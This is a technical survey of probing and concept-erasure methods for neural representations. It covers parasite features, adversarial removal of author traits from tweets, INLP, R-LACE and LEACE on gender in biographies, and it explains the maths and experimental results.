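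In a smaller network that compared pairs of vectors, certain variables had seemed harder to find in the last layer than in earlier ones when the map was linear. The difference disappeared with a non-linear map, which also matched the algorithm more than 80% of the time in a network with random weights. The exception was an algorithm that copies the first vector unchanged and then computes the answer in one step. None of the maps scored much above 50% on it. The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that training will find it, and Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

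The maps for the sentence task also failed when the test sentences contained new names. Similarly, a probe trained on a control task does no better than chance on words it hasn't seen. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to such tests. They otherwise advise deciding case by case. Researchers with good reason to think that the variable is linear should use a linear map, and others have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. They admit that they lean towards the linear hypothesis because linear maps behave better, but that they can't turn this intuition into an argument.

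In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear alignment map can also make an unused feature appear to control a model's behaviour. For example, a language model might have a unit n that makes the next verb singular (−1) or plural (+1), and a unit g that is −1 when the subject is male and +1 when the subject is female. Unit g has no outgoing connections, and the subject's gender has no effect on the verb. Suppose the alignment map rewrites (g, n) as (g, n − g). The sentence "The man next to the counter" has g = −1 and n = −1, which becomes (−1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate with the value +1 from a sentence about a woman gives (1, 0), which the inverse map turns into g = 1 and n = 1. The model now continues with "are", as if gender controlled the verb.

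They call this a *parasite feature*. It joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. In general, if d is the separating direction, the edit changes the representation h of one sentence, using the representation h_s of another, to

h′ = h + (d·(h_s − h))·w

where w points at least partly along the steering direction. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always produce such an edit if both directions exist, they aren't parallel, and the two classes are far enough apart and compact enough along d. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

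The same thing happened in real models. In Pythia-1b, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar map made a review's topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model called the review positive or negative. The "carry" edit from the previous section was also a parasite. The same method could make the carry shift the answer by any number from 1 to 9, not just by 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Since carrying a one has nothing to do with adding 7, success at adding 10 is poor evidence that the model represents a carry.

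Sutter and colleagues suggest examining the directions. They moved activations across the plane the map had found and recorded the output at each point. For the parasites, the line that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the line that changed the output. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two could align, and sentences already lay in the region that produced their own output. Deleting the plane is a further check, but a small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

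### Restricting the probe or reporting its complexity

Hewitt and Liang's results support using a small probe, preferably a linear one. This is a sensible default for questions about the form of a code, because such a probe memorises less and loses little accuracy when the code is linear. But it misses codes like the onion in small recurrent networks. It can also still succeed on random features, because restricting the probe doesn't remove the non-linearity in the network.

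Voita and Titov allow a large probe but count its complexity in the score, which is a description length. This puts linear and non-linear codes on the same scale without setting a limit on complexity in advance. But the score depends on the family of probes. With a standard neural network as the probe, the description length would have made the onion's contents look almost inaccessible, although a probe built to peel it could read them. The score is best read as the difficulty for a stated kind of learner, since an unusual code can be easy for one kind and hard for another.

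Reporting the probe's complexity seems the better policy when the form of the code is unknown, with the linear probe as the simplest one reported. Neither policy replaces the more direct checks. Testing on words or names that were absent from the training data removes the benefit of memorising them. It doesn't show whether the probe relies on random features, because a probe on a random network can also generalise well to new inputs of the same kind. Researchers should therefore also run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

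The argument for a weak probe mostly doesn't apply to an erasure test, which measures how much information anyone can extract, regardless of how the network encodes it. Researchers should therefore use the strongest attacker they can build.

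## Author traits in tweets: an adversary at chance, an attacker above it

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to classify tweets while hiding the author's race, gender or age from an adversary. By the end of training, the adversary did little better than chance. But an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary, trained afterwards on the frozen representations, could still predict the trait better than chance.

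The race labels came from DIAL, a collection of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. An algorithm had labeled the tweets by dialect, using each author's location and choice of words. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets classed as African-American or Standard American English with over 80% confidence, and used the two dialects as proxies for Black and white authors. Because these race labels are based on dialect, race is unusually easy to predict from the text. The labels for gender and age (18–34, or 35 and over) came from PAN16, which has up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users. Annotators looked up these traits on LinkedIn.

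The two main tasks were to tell whether a tweet had contained happy or sad emojis and whether it had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emojis and user names first. They trained on about 160,000 tweets, tested on 10,000, and balanced the data so that guessing would get 50% on every label. The encoder was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. A classifier with one hidden layer predicted the main label from the encoder's representation, which was its final state of 300 activations.

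They first measured how accurately an attacker could recover each trait when the network was trained with no penalty for encoding it. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Main task | Trait | Network trained to predict the trait | Attacker, balanced data | Attacker, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Mention | Race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
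| Mention | Age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 59.7 |

In the skewed data, one group wrote 80% of the tweets in one main class and 20% in the other. The attacker still trained on balanced data, so it couldn't score well just by predicting the trait from sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg also attacked DeepMoji, a published encoder trained to predict emojis on 1.2 billion tweets. From its representations, the attacker predicted race with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%, about as accurately as networks trained directly on those traits.

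### Adversarial training, one batch at a time

To remove the traits, Elazar and Goldberg used a method from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Ganin and Lempitsky wanted a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic ones, to work on another kind for which they had no labels. They therefore trained the network to hide which kind an image belonged to. With tweets, each training step works as follows:

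1. The encoder turns a batch of 32 tweets into representations.
2. The main classifier predicts the main label y from them, with loss L_y, and the adversary predicts the trait z, with loss L_z.
3. The main classifier changes its weights to lower L_y, and the adversary changes its weights to lower L_z.
4. The encoder changes its weights to lower L_y and *raise* L_z.

If θ_e, θ_c and θ_a are the weights of the encoder, the main classifier and the adversary, and μ is the step size, the updates are

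θ_c ← θ_c − μ·∂L_y/∂θ_c

θ_a ← θ_a − μ·∂L_z/∂θ_a

θ_e ← θ_e − μ·(∂L_y/∂θ_e − λ·∂L_z/∂θ_e)

The number λ sets how much weight the encoder's training puts on defeating the adversary. The minus sign in front of λ is the only difference from ordinary training, and Ganin and Lempitsky implemented it with a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes the representation forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so standard software can carry out all three updates at once.

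From one batch, then, the adversary learns which features of the current representations go with the trait, and the encoder learns to weaken or reverse the features the adversary currently uses. Together they are looking for a solution to the minimax problem

min over θ_e, θ_c of max over θ_a of [L_y(θ_e, θ_c) − λ·L_z(θ_e, θ_a)]

The inner maximum requires the best possible adversary for the current encoder. If training found that adversary, 1 bit minus its loss would be the usable information about a balanced trait for that family of classifiers, and the encoder would be minimising that information. In practice, the adversary takes one step and then the encoder changes. Ganin and Lempitsky note that the adversary must be optimally trained for its loss to measure how much the groups' representations differ, and that these representations keep changing during learning.

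### What the attacker recovered

After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained an attacker on the same tweets the adversary had seen. The adversary's distance from 50% in this table is derived from the gap they report between the attacker and the adversary.

| Main task | Trait | Attacker, no adversarial training (%) | Adversary, points from 50% | Attacker, after adversarial training (%) |
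|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 1.0 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 3.9 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 0.5 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 0.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing on race in the sentiment network, but only about a sixth of its advantage on gender in the mention network. Accuracy on the main task fell by 2 to 3 points in three of the four cases and rose slightly in the fourth. On 166,000 new tweets, the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment network was 59.7%, higher than the original 56.0%.

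Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary in several ways. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units while keeping the attacker at 300, varied λ from 0.5 to 5, and trained the encoder against several adversaries with different random starts. The table lists the attacker's accuracy in percent. For the larger adversaries and the other values of λ, it shows only the setting that leaked least.

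| Training | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age | Sentiment, race, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 | 73.5 |
| One adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| Best larger adversary | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 | 63.8 |
| Best other λ | 56.8 | 54.9 | 53.2 | 62.0 |
| Five adversaries | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 | 58.6 |

Choosing the best setting after seeing the results makes these methods look better than they are, but even then none of them reduced the attacker's accuracy to 50%. On the skewed data, every larger adversary left more information about race than the standard one. Using five adversaries gave the most consistent improvement, but using two left more information about race than using one. With ten, the model could not learn the main task, and with λ = 5 the sentiment classifier stayed at 50%. Resetting the adversary's weights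 at intervals, training it alone for a while first, and giving it more layers didn't help.

### Why the adversary can fail while the trait is still there

A small example shows how an adversary can hover around chance without any erasure. Suppose the encoder stores a trait t, which is +1 or −1, as the single number a·t. The adversary multiplies this by a weight w and predicts the sign of the result, so it is right when a and w have the same sign and wrong when they differ. With the logistic loss, one step of training changes the two numbers to

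a ← a − μλs·w

w ← w + μs·a

where s = σ(−aw) is always positive. For small steps, a² + λw² stays constant, so the pair (a, w) travels round an ellipse and never settles at the centre, where the trait would be gone. The adversary is right on half of the ellipse and wrong on the other half, and if the ellipse is small its accuracy averages close to 50%. But a fresh attacker on the frozen encoder would be right every time, except at the two points where a = 0.

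A real encoder has many features, so its adversary won't necessarily swing between perfect and very poor predictions as this one does. The example still shows two weaknesses of the method. The adversary is always trained against an earlier version of the encoder, and the encoder is rewarded for making the adversary confidently wrong, which requires keeping the information.

The other possible cause is that the adversary belongs to one family of classifiers, and the encoder might move a trait into a form that no classifier in that family can decode. This happened when one of the BlueDot entrants trained a network against a linear adversary and non-linear probes could still decode the concept. But Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had exactly the same architecture as the adversary, so the adversary could have decoded whatever the attacker recovered if it had had different weights. Their results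 support incomplete removal and give no evidence that the encoder hid the trait in a form the adversary could not decode. They never tried a stronger type of attacker, so the encoder may also have hidden some information in that way.

Elazar and Goldberg also trained attackers on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, which suggests that information about author traits remained even in tweets the encoder and adversary had trained on. They then trained ten encoders against adversaries and looked for tweets whose author's race at least nine of ten attackers got right. Many contained unusual words or spellings, such as "Bestfrand". Words in these tweets were rarer than words in tweets that split the attackers, which suggests that the encoder had too few examples to learn to neutralise them.

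Rare words explain only part of the leak, however. The attacker's accuracy was 59.3% when Elazar and Goldberg combined a leaky encoder's word vectors with a well-guarded encoder's recurrent layer, and 67.8% when they combined the leaky recurrent layer with the guarded word vectors. Most of the leak therefore came from how the network combined words. These results don't establish whether the encoder left the remaining signal in place or kept changing how it was encoded as the adversary adapted. One could find out by training an attacker on an early version of the encoder and testing it on later versions from the same run.

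Even an adversary trained to its optimum may fail to remove a trait. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, analyse a simple case with a frozen encoder, one added linear layer and linear classifiers. In their example, profession is the main task and gender is the trait to remove. Two projections both leave the gender classifier at 50% and the profession classifier at 100%, but the one that mixes in some gender separates the professions by a wider margin, so training moves towards it. The failure here does come from the family of classifiers the adversary belongs to. In their experiments, which included tweets, adversarially trained networks on most datasets kept about as much of the concept as networks trained without an adversary.

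### Whether the leak extends to other authors

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, objected in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019) that the attacker might rely on chance patterns in one sample of tweets. They repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the attackers on authors who weren't in the training data. After adversarial training, accuracy on new PAN16 authors was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On a separately collected set of tweets by 100 authors, it was 52.6% for gender. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, it was mostly within a percentage point of 50%, but it reached 55.1% for age on blogs.

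This weakens the gender and age results considerably. Elazar and Goldberg even counted two attackers' scores of about 43% on held-out tweets as leakage, because one could reverse the predictions. But an attacker wouldn't know to do that, and one would expect such scores from patterns that hold in one sample and reverse in another.

But the attackers on networks trained *without* an adversary generalised just as badly, with 50.9% accuracy for gender on the 100 new authors. The mention networks may never have encoded much about gender that holds for people in general, in which case they were a poor test of removal. Barrett and colleagues also didn't train attackers on the new samples, so they measured how well an old attack transfers, not how much a new one could extract. They didn't retest race, so the 59.7% for race on new tweets still stands. They describe their findings as "orthogonal"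 to the main claim that adversarial training can fail to remove a trait.

### Adversarial Scrubber

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, proposed a version of adversarial training that they argued would converge without leaking the trait. Their Adversarial Scrubber puts a small network, the scrubber, between a BERT encoder and the two classifiers. Each step updates the adversary first, then updates everything else to minimise

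L_y − λ₁·H(d) + λ₂·δ(d)

where d is the adversary's predicted probabilities, H(d) is their entropy, and δ(d) is roughly the probability on the correct trait. Entropy is highest when the adversary gives every option the same probability, so the first penalty doesn't reward making it confidently wrong. The second one does. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that with two-valued traits, the scrubber learned to make the adversary predict the opposite group, and a new probe could still recover the trait. They therefore used δ only on a dataset with three gender labels. This is direct evidence of an adversary failing on information that was in plain view.

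The convergence proof assumes that training converges, that the adversary's loss is convex in its weights, that the adversary is strong enough to predict the trait as well as possible, and that training starts from a representation with no information about the trait. These assumptions remove most of the difficulty. A linear adversary has a convex loss but can't extract the trait from every encoding, while a network with hidden layers can handle more encodings but doesn't have a convex loss. In practice, training starts from BERT, whose representations of biographies identified gender almost perfectly. The proof also includes the claim that raising the entropy always raises the adversary's loss, which is false when the adversary is wrong. If it puts 10% on the correct label, moving to 50% raises the entropy but cuts the loss from 3.3 bits to 1.

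The experiments were more encouraging. On tweets, the scrubber reduced the attacker's advantage over guessing from 18.5 points to 0.8 for gender, from 10.1 to 4.7 for age, and from 31.2 to 8.2 for race. Elazar and Goldberg's five adversaries had left a smaller advantage for race, 4.8 points, but they started with a weaker encoder, where the advantage was only 14.5 points.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also measured the description length of the trait labels, which should be longer when the labels are harder for a probe to predict. For race it rose from 176 to 291, apparently in kilobits. With 166,000 labels, the higher figure is about 1.75 bits per label, but sending a two-valued label without any probe takes only 1 bit. The probes must have been making confident mistakes, so the increase partly measures how badly they were calibrated. With untouched BERT, the description length was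 already 1.46 bits per label, even though an attacker could predict race from it fairly well.

Later tests did not uphold the claim that the scrubber stops leaks. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, compared it with a new eraser that needs no adversary. They scored attackers by F1, which combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group. For most settings they list the same description lengths as the 2021 paper, so they probably reused those results, but two comparisons were new. In a network trained to detect mentions, attackers predicting race still scored 21.7 points above the majority baseline after scrubbing, compared with 28.7 without it. After the scrubber had removed age and gender together, attackers scored within about 2 points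 of the baseline on each trait, but 9.1 points above it on the four combinations of the two. A representation can therefore hide two traits separately and still reveal something about their combination, much as each unit of the XOR code alone gives no information about the hidden bit.

Others had trouble getting adversarial training to work. *BLIND* (2022) tried it as a baseline and found it "highly unstable and impractical". In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of removing demographic information from tabular data and chest X-rays. They checked the methods with fresh attackers, ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks, and found that most well-known methods, including adversarial training, fail to remove the information accurately.

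## Gender in biographies: exact erasure against linear probes

Adversarial training changes a network as it learns, but a concept can also be erased after training by applying a fixed linear map to the network's representations. This can work perfectly against linear probes, because there is an exact condition for success and a formula for a map that meets it. Researchers have compared the main methods on a collection of online biographies, where the task is to predict a person's profession and the concept to erase is gender.

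### The Bias in Bios dataset

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 biographies from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They searched for lines that start with a name, followed by "is a" and one of 28 occupations. The most common occupation is professor, with 118,400 biographies, and the rarest is rapper, with 1,406. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. A classifier has to predict the occupation from the biography with the sentence that states it removed.

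The measure of bias is the share of women in an occupation whom the classifier labels correctly, minus the same share for men. This gap was higher in occupations with a higher share of women, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 for three types of classifier. Such gaps make existing imbalances worse. If 20% of surgeons are women, and a classifier recognises 60% of the female surgeons and 80% of the male ones, then women make up only 16% of the surgeons it recognises. Deleting first names and gendered pronouns from the text lowered the correlations only to 0.71–0.74, so other words must also carry information about gender.

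### Why one gender direction was not enough

People first tried to delete gender from word vectors. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its component along a single direction, roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". They then set this component to zero for words that have no gender by definition, such as "nurse" and "math".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that this mostly hides the bias. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, then used a clustering algorithm to split their edited vectors into two groups without labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel, which classifies points by their distances to training examples, to predict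 the original bias of 1,000 words. It correctly classified 88.9% of 4,000 other words, compared with 98.3% before the edit. For example, the edited vector for "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

The labels in this test come from the deleted component, so the result means that a word's remaining components predict the deleted one. The test used an RBF kernel, which is non-linear, so it doesn't show whether a linear probe could do the same. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) tested a linear classifier after deleting ten directions, each the difference between two words such as "woman" and "man". The classifier was still 80.7% accurate, so a good deal of the information that the hand-picked directions missed was linear.

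### Repeated projection

Ravfogel and colleagues let classifiers find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats two steps until a new classifier does no better than the majority baseline:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, and call its weights w.
2. Delete the component along w from every representation: x′ = x − w(w·x)/(w·w).

The old classifier now gives every input the same answer, but a new one can often find another useful direction. On GloVe word vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and to 49.3% after 35.

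For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used BERT's last-layer vector for a special symbol at the start of the text. They ran 300 rounds, and in each one they trained the gender classifier on a single profession, chosen at random. Otherwise the method might hide gender in the dataset as a whole while leaving it readable among, say, nurses. Accuracy on professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

INLP needs many rounds because it deletes the direction that a classifier reads, which may not be the direction that stores the concept. In the earlier example where "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1), deleting the reading direction (1, −1) left "cat" readable along the diagonal. INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes the diagonal and leaves nothing of either "cat" or "happy". *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes the same problem in terms of length, noting that each projection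 shortens the vectors, so enough of them reduce every representation to zero.

### Erasure as a game

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, chose all the directions together by playing an eraser against a classifier. Their method, R-LACE, looks for a solution to

min over θ of max over P of Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ·Pxᵢ)

where θ is the weights of a linear classifier, ℓ is its loss, and P is a matrix that deletes k perpendicular directions and leaves everything else alone. The classifier tries to lower the loss, and the eraser chooses P to raise it.

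Optimising over such matrices directly is hard because the average of two of them is usually not another one. During training, R-LACE therefore allows all their averages, which are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It alternates between gradient steps for the classifier and for P, and after each step for P it moves P to the nearest allowed matrix.

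This is a form of adversarial training, but the network stays frozen and the eraser can only shrink features. In the one-number example of the previous section, the encoder stored a trait as a·t and kept circling because a could change sign. If a had to stay between 0 and 1, the adversary's weight w would never fall, so once w was positive, a would shrink to 0 and stay there.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training on the biographies, using gradient reversal and two types of adversary. By the end of training, both adversaries predicted gender at close to chance. New classifiers then predicted gender from the frozen representations with over 99% accuracy, compared with 96.9% from the representations of a BERT trained on professions without an adversary. This is a much larger failure than Elazar and Goldberg found on tweets.

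### The exact condition for linear erasure

*LEACE* gives a simple test of whether linear erasure has succeeded. A representation is *linearly guarded* if no linear predictor does better on the concept than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. Belrose and colleagues prove that three statements are equivalent:

- All classes have the same mean representation.
- Every unit of the representation has zero covariance with the concept.
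- The representation is linearly guarded.

The proof is short for a concept z that is 0 or 1. Let p be the share of examples with z = 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the mean representations of the two classes. The covariance between the representation x and the concept is

c = E[xz] − E[x]·E[z] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

Because both classes occur, p(1 − p) isn't zero, so c is zero exactly when the two means are equal, which links the first two statements.

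Next, suppose the means are equal, and take any linear predictor w·x + b. Because the loss is convex, replacing each prediction in a class with the class's average prediction cannot increase the average loss. The average predictions for the two classes, w·m₁ + b and w·m₀ + b, are equal because the means are equal. So always guessing this number does at least as well as the predictor, and the representation is linearly guarded.

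For the other direction, start from the best constant guess under log loss, which has w = 0 and predicts the probability p for everyone. The slope of the average loss with respect to w at this point, in natural-log units, is

E[(p − z)x] = p·E[x] − E[zx] = −c

If c isn't zero, a small step in the direction c lowers the loss, so a linear predictor beats the constant guess. A linearly guarded representation must therefore have c = 0. The same argument works for more than two classes, with one 0/1 label per class.

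The result also says which linear maps succeed. If an eraser replaces x by Px + b, the covariance with the concept changes from c to Pc, so the erasure is exact if and only if

Pc = 0

This explains why one dimension is enough for gender. If P deletes a single direction at a right angle to everything it keeps, it can satisfy the condition only by deleting the direction of c, the difference between the class means. An exact solution to R-LACE's game for k = 1 must delete the same direction, which one can compute without training by subtracting one class mean from the other. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed this method under the name Mean Projection. On word vectors, it guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

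### The LEACE formula

Many matrices satisfy Pc = 0, including the one that sets everything to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the map that satisfies it while moving the representations by the smallest mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean representation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation, and W = Σ^(−1/2) is the whitening matrix. W⁺ undoes the whitening. Π projects onto the direction Wc or, with more than two classes, onto the space spanned by several such directions.

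Whitening rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, which makes components at right angles to each other uncorrelated. In the original data, such components may be correlated, so removing one can also remove part of a correlated feature that is unrelated to the concept. In the whitened data, LEACE can isolate the component that is correlated with the concept, convert it back to the original scale and subtract it from x.

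When the concept has two values and Σ is invertible, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c·[g·(x − μ)]/(g·c), where g = Σ⁻¹c

The vector g is the direction that a linear regression uses to predict the concept, and c is the direction in which the class means differ. LEACE measures the concept along g and subtracts it along c.

In the "cat" and "happy" example, suppose each word is present half the time, independently of the other. The representation is then x = (cat + happy, happy), where each word stands for 0 or 1. Its covariance with "cat" is c = (¼, 0), and g works out as (1, −1), the reading vector from before. Since g·(x − μ) = cat − ½, LEACE gives

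r(x) = x − (1, 0)·(cat − ½) = (happy + ½, happy)

It has replaced the contribution of "cat" by its average and left "happy" as it was. The table compares the methods.

| | Neither | Cat | Happy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Deleting the difference in means | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
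| LEACE | (½, 0) | (½, 0) | (1½, 1) | (1½, 1) |

The average squared change is 2 for INLP, 1.5 for deleting the difference in means and 0.25 for LEACE. LEACE's change is smaller partly because it keeps the overall mean fixed. If the deletion set the first unit to its mean of 1 instead of to 0, its average squared change would be 0.5.

### Results on the biographies

The first six rows of this table come from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, who first compressed BERT's vectors to 300 dimensions. The LEACE row comes from Belrose and colleagues' experiment on the same kind of BERT vectors, where accuracy at predicting professions was 79.3% before erasure. The gender classifiers are all linear.

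| Method | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8 | 77.3 |
| Always guessing the commonest label | – | 53.5 | 30.0 |
| LEACE | 1 | chance | 77.3, or 78.1 after refitting |

Removing one well-chosen dimension hid gender from linear probes as effectively as removing a hundred with INLP, and it lowered accuracy on professions by 0.3 points instead of 7.2. The number of dimensions INLP removed therefore reflected how it searches and was not evidence that BERT spreads gender over a hundred directions, although *Null It Out* had drawn that kind of conclusion about word vectors.

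R-LACE comes close to exact erasure, but in Belrose and colleagues' comparison only LEACE reduced linear probes to chance accuracy with a small edit. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, because it needs only means and covariances. Its guarantee is approximate on new biographies, because their class means will differ slightly from those of the biographies used to fit it.

Belrose and colleagues first applied the existing profession classifier to the LEACE-erased representations, and its root-mean-square gap between the genders across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Linear probes still could not detect gender across the whole dataset. The gap probably returned because LEACE equalises the averages for men and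 women overall, but not necessarily within each profession. Male and female nurses, for example, can still have different averages, which a refitted classifier can use. INLP addresses this by training on one profession at a time, but it removes many more dimensions.

### What passes through linear erasure

LEACE removes exactly what linear predictors can use, and a small example shows how much else can remain. Let s and n be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the representation be

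x = (s, n, sn)

The concept is s. All three units have mean 0 and variance 1. The units are also uncorrelated, because the average of s·n is 0, the average of s·sn is the average of n, and the average of n·sn is the average of s. Σ is therefore the identity matrix, and whitening changes nothing. Only the first unit has any covariance with s, so LEACE deletes it:

r(x) = (0, n, sn)

Both classes now have mean 0, and no linear predictor beats a constant guess under a convex loss. But multiplying the two remaining units gives

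n·sn = n²s = s

which is the concept without error. The remaining units are the XOR code from the first section, with s as the hidden bit. (A linear threshold is still right 75% of the time, as explained there.) The representation contained 1 bit about s before the erasure and contains 1 bit after it. Only the part that was available as a direction has gone.

LEACE does not affect a concept stored purely as a distance. In the distance code, both class means are 0, so c = 0, Π is zero, and the formula reduces to r(x) = x. A linear attacker fails both before and after LEACE. BlueDot's "country" concept is close to this case. Its two class means differ slightly in any sample, so LEACE would make a small edit, but the ring and the cluster inside it would remain.

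Non-linear classifiers can also recover much of the information that linear erasure leaves in real representations. After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier predicted a word's gender bias with 49.3% accuracy, but a neural network with one hidden layer reached 85.0%. An SVM with an RBF kernel was at chance on the same vectors, so a researcher who had tried only the SVM might have concluded that the erasure was complete. After R-LACE removed a single dimension from GloVe vectors, both non-linear classifiers were over 90% accurate. The SVM may have failed after INLP because INLP removed more dimensions, or because the kernel settings were poor.

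None of this contradicts the guarantees, and the inventors of all three methods warned about it. Ravfogel and colleagues advised passing the output of INLP or R-LACE only to linear classifiers, such as a network's last layer. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, still call this the basic limit of linear methods. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting a representation against every non-linear attacker without damaging it requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation might hold the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find what to delete.

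### Classifiers on top of an erased representation

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues show that a linear classifier's predicted profession can depend on gender even when gender is linearly guarded, so the advice to use only linear classifiers is not always safe. They call a representation log-linearly guarded if log-linear models can extract almost no usable information about the concept from it. Log-linear models include logistic regression and its multiclass version, the softmax classifier.

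They first prove a positive result for two-valued concepts and two-valued predictions, such as gender and whether a review is positive. The result also assumes that classifiers output only two probabilities, δ on one side of a linear boundary and 1 − δ on the other. If no such classifier can extract more than ε bits about gender from the representation, then none can extract more than ε bits about gender from the predicted label.

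The label only records which side of a line the representation falls on, so any guess of gender from the label assigns one probability to each side. That guess is itself a two-probability classifier of the original representation, and by assumption no such classifier predicts gender well.

The example above shows why the restriction to two probabilities matters. After LEACE, (n, sn) is guarded against ordinary logistic regression. Now suppose a two-valued classifier outputs "yes" when n + sn is greater than 1, which happens only when n and s are both +1. A "yes" proves that s = +1, and a "no" lowers the probability of s = +1 to one third. The label therefore reveals about 0.31 bits of the concept, although logistic regression could extract nothing about it from the representation. The theorem doesn't cover this case because a two-probability classifier can use the same threshold, so the representation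 was never guarded against such classifiers.

Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version in terms of accuracy. If both genders are equally common and no linear classifier beats the majority baseline by more than ε, the two genders' rates of each label can differ by at most 4ε, summed over both labels. The example reaches this limit. Its linear threshold beats the baseline by 0.25, so the limit is 1. Half of the data points with s = +1 get a "yes" and none of the others do, so the rates differ by ½ for "yes" and ½ for "no". A single yes/no decision can therefore still reveal a fairly large amount about the erased attribute, even when the erasure is exact for log loss.

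With more than two output classes, the whole concept can leak. A softmax classifier computes one score per class, each a weighted sum, and predicts the class with the highest score. Give four classes the weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), where α is a positive number. On the erased units (n, sn), the scores are:

| (n, sn) | s | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
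| (1, 1) | +1 | 2α | 0 | −2α | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 2α | 0 | −2α |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | −2α | 0 | 2α | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | −2α | 0 | 2α |

Each score has the same average for s = +1 as for s = −1, so the scores are still linearly guarded. But choosing the highest score is a non-linear step, and it identifies the point. With a large α, the softmax probability of the highest-scoring class is close to 1. A second logistic regression that receives only the predicted class can recover s by giving positive weights to classes 1 and 3 and negative weights to classes 2 and 4.

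Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this construction. If several flat boundaries divide the space into K regions, and everyone in a region has the same value of the concept, then some K-class classifier reveals nearly the full bit of information about the concept.

They tested both results on BERT's vectors for the biographies after R-LACE. For the two-valued case they used 15 random pairs of professions. A two-class model trained to reveal gender recovered some information on held-out biographies, because R-LACE's solution doesn't generalise perfectly. Classifiers trained to predict the profession leaked much less. But models with four to eight freely chosen classes recovered almost all the information about gender.

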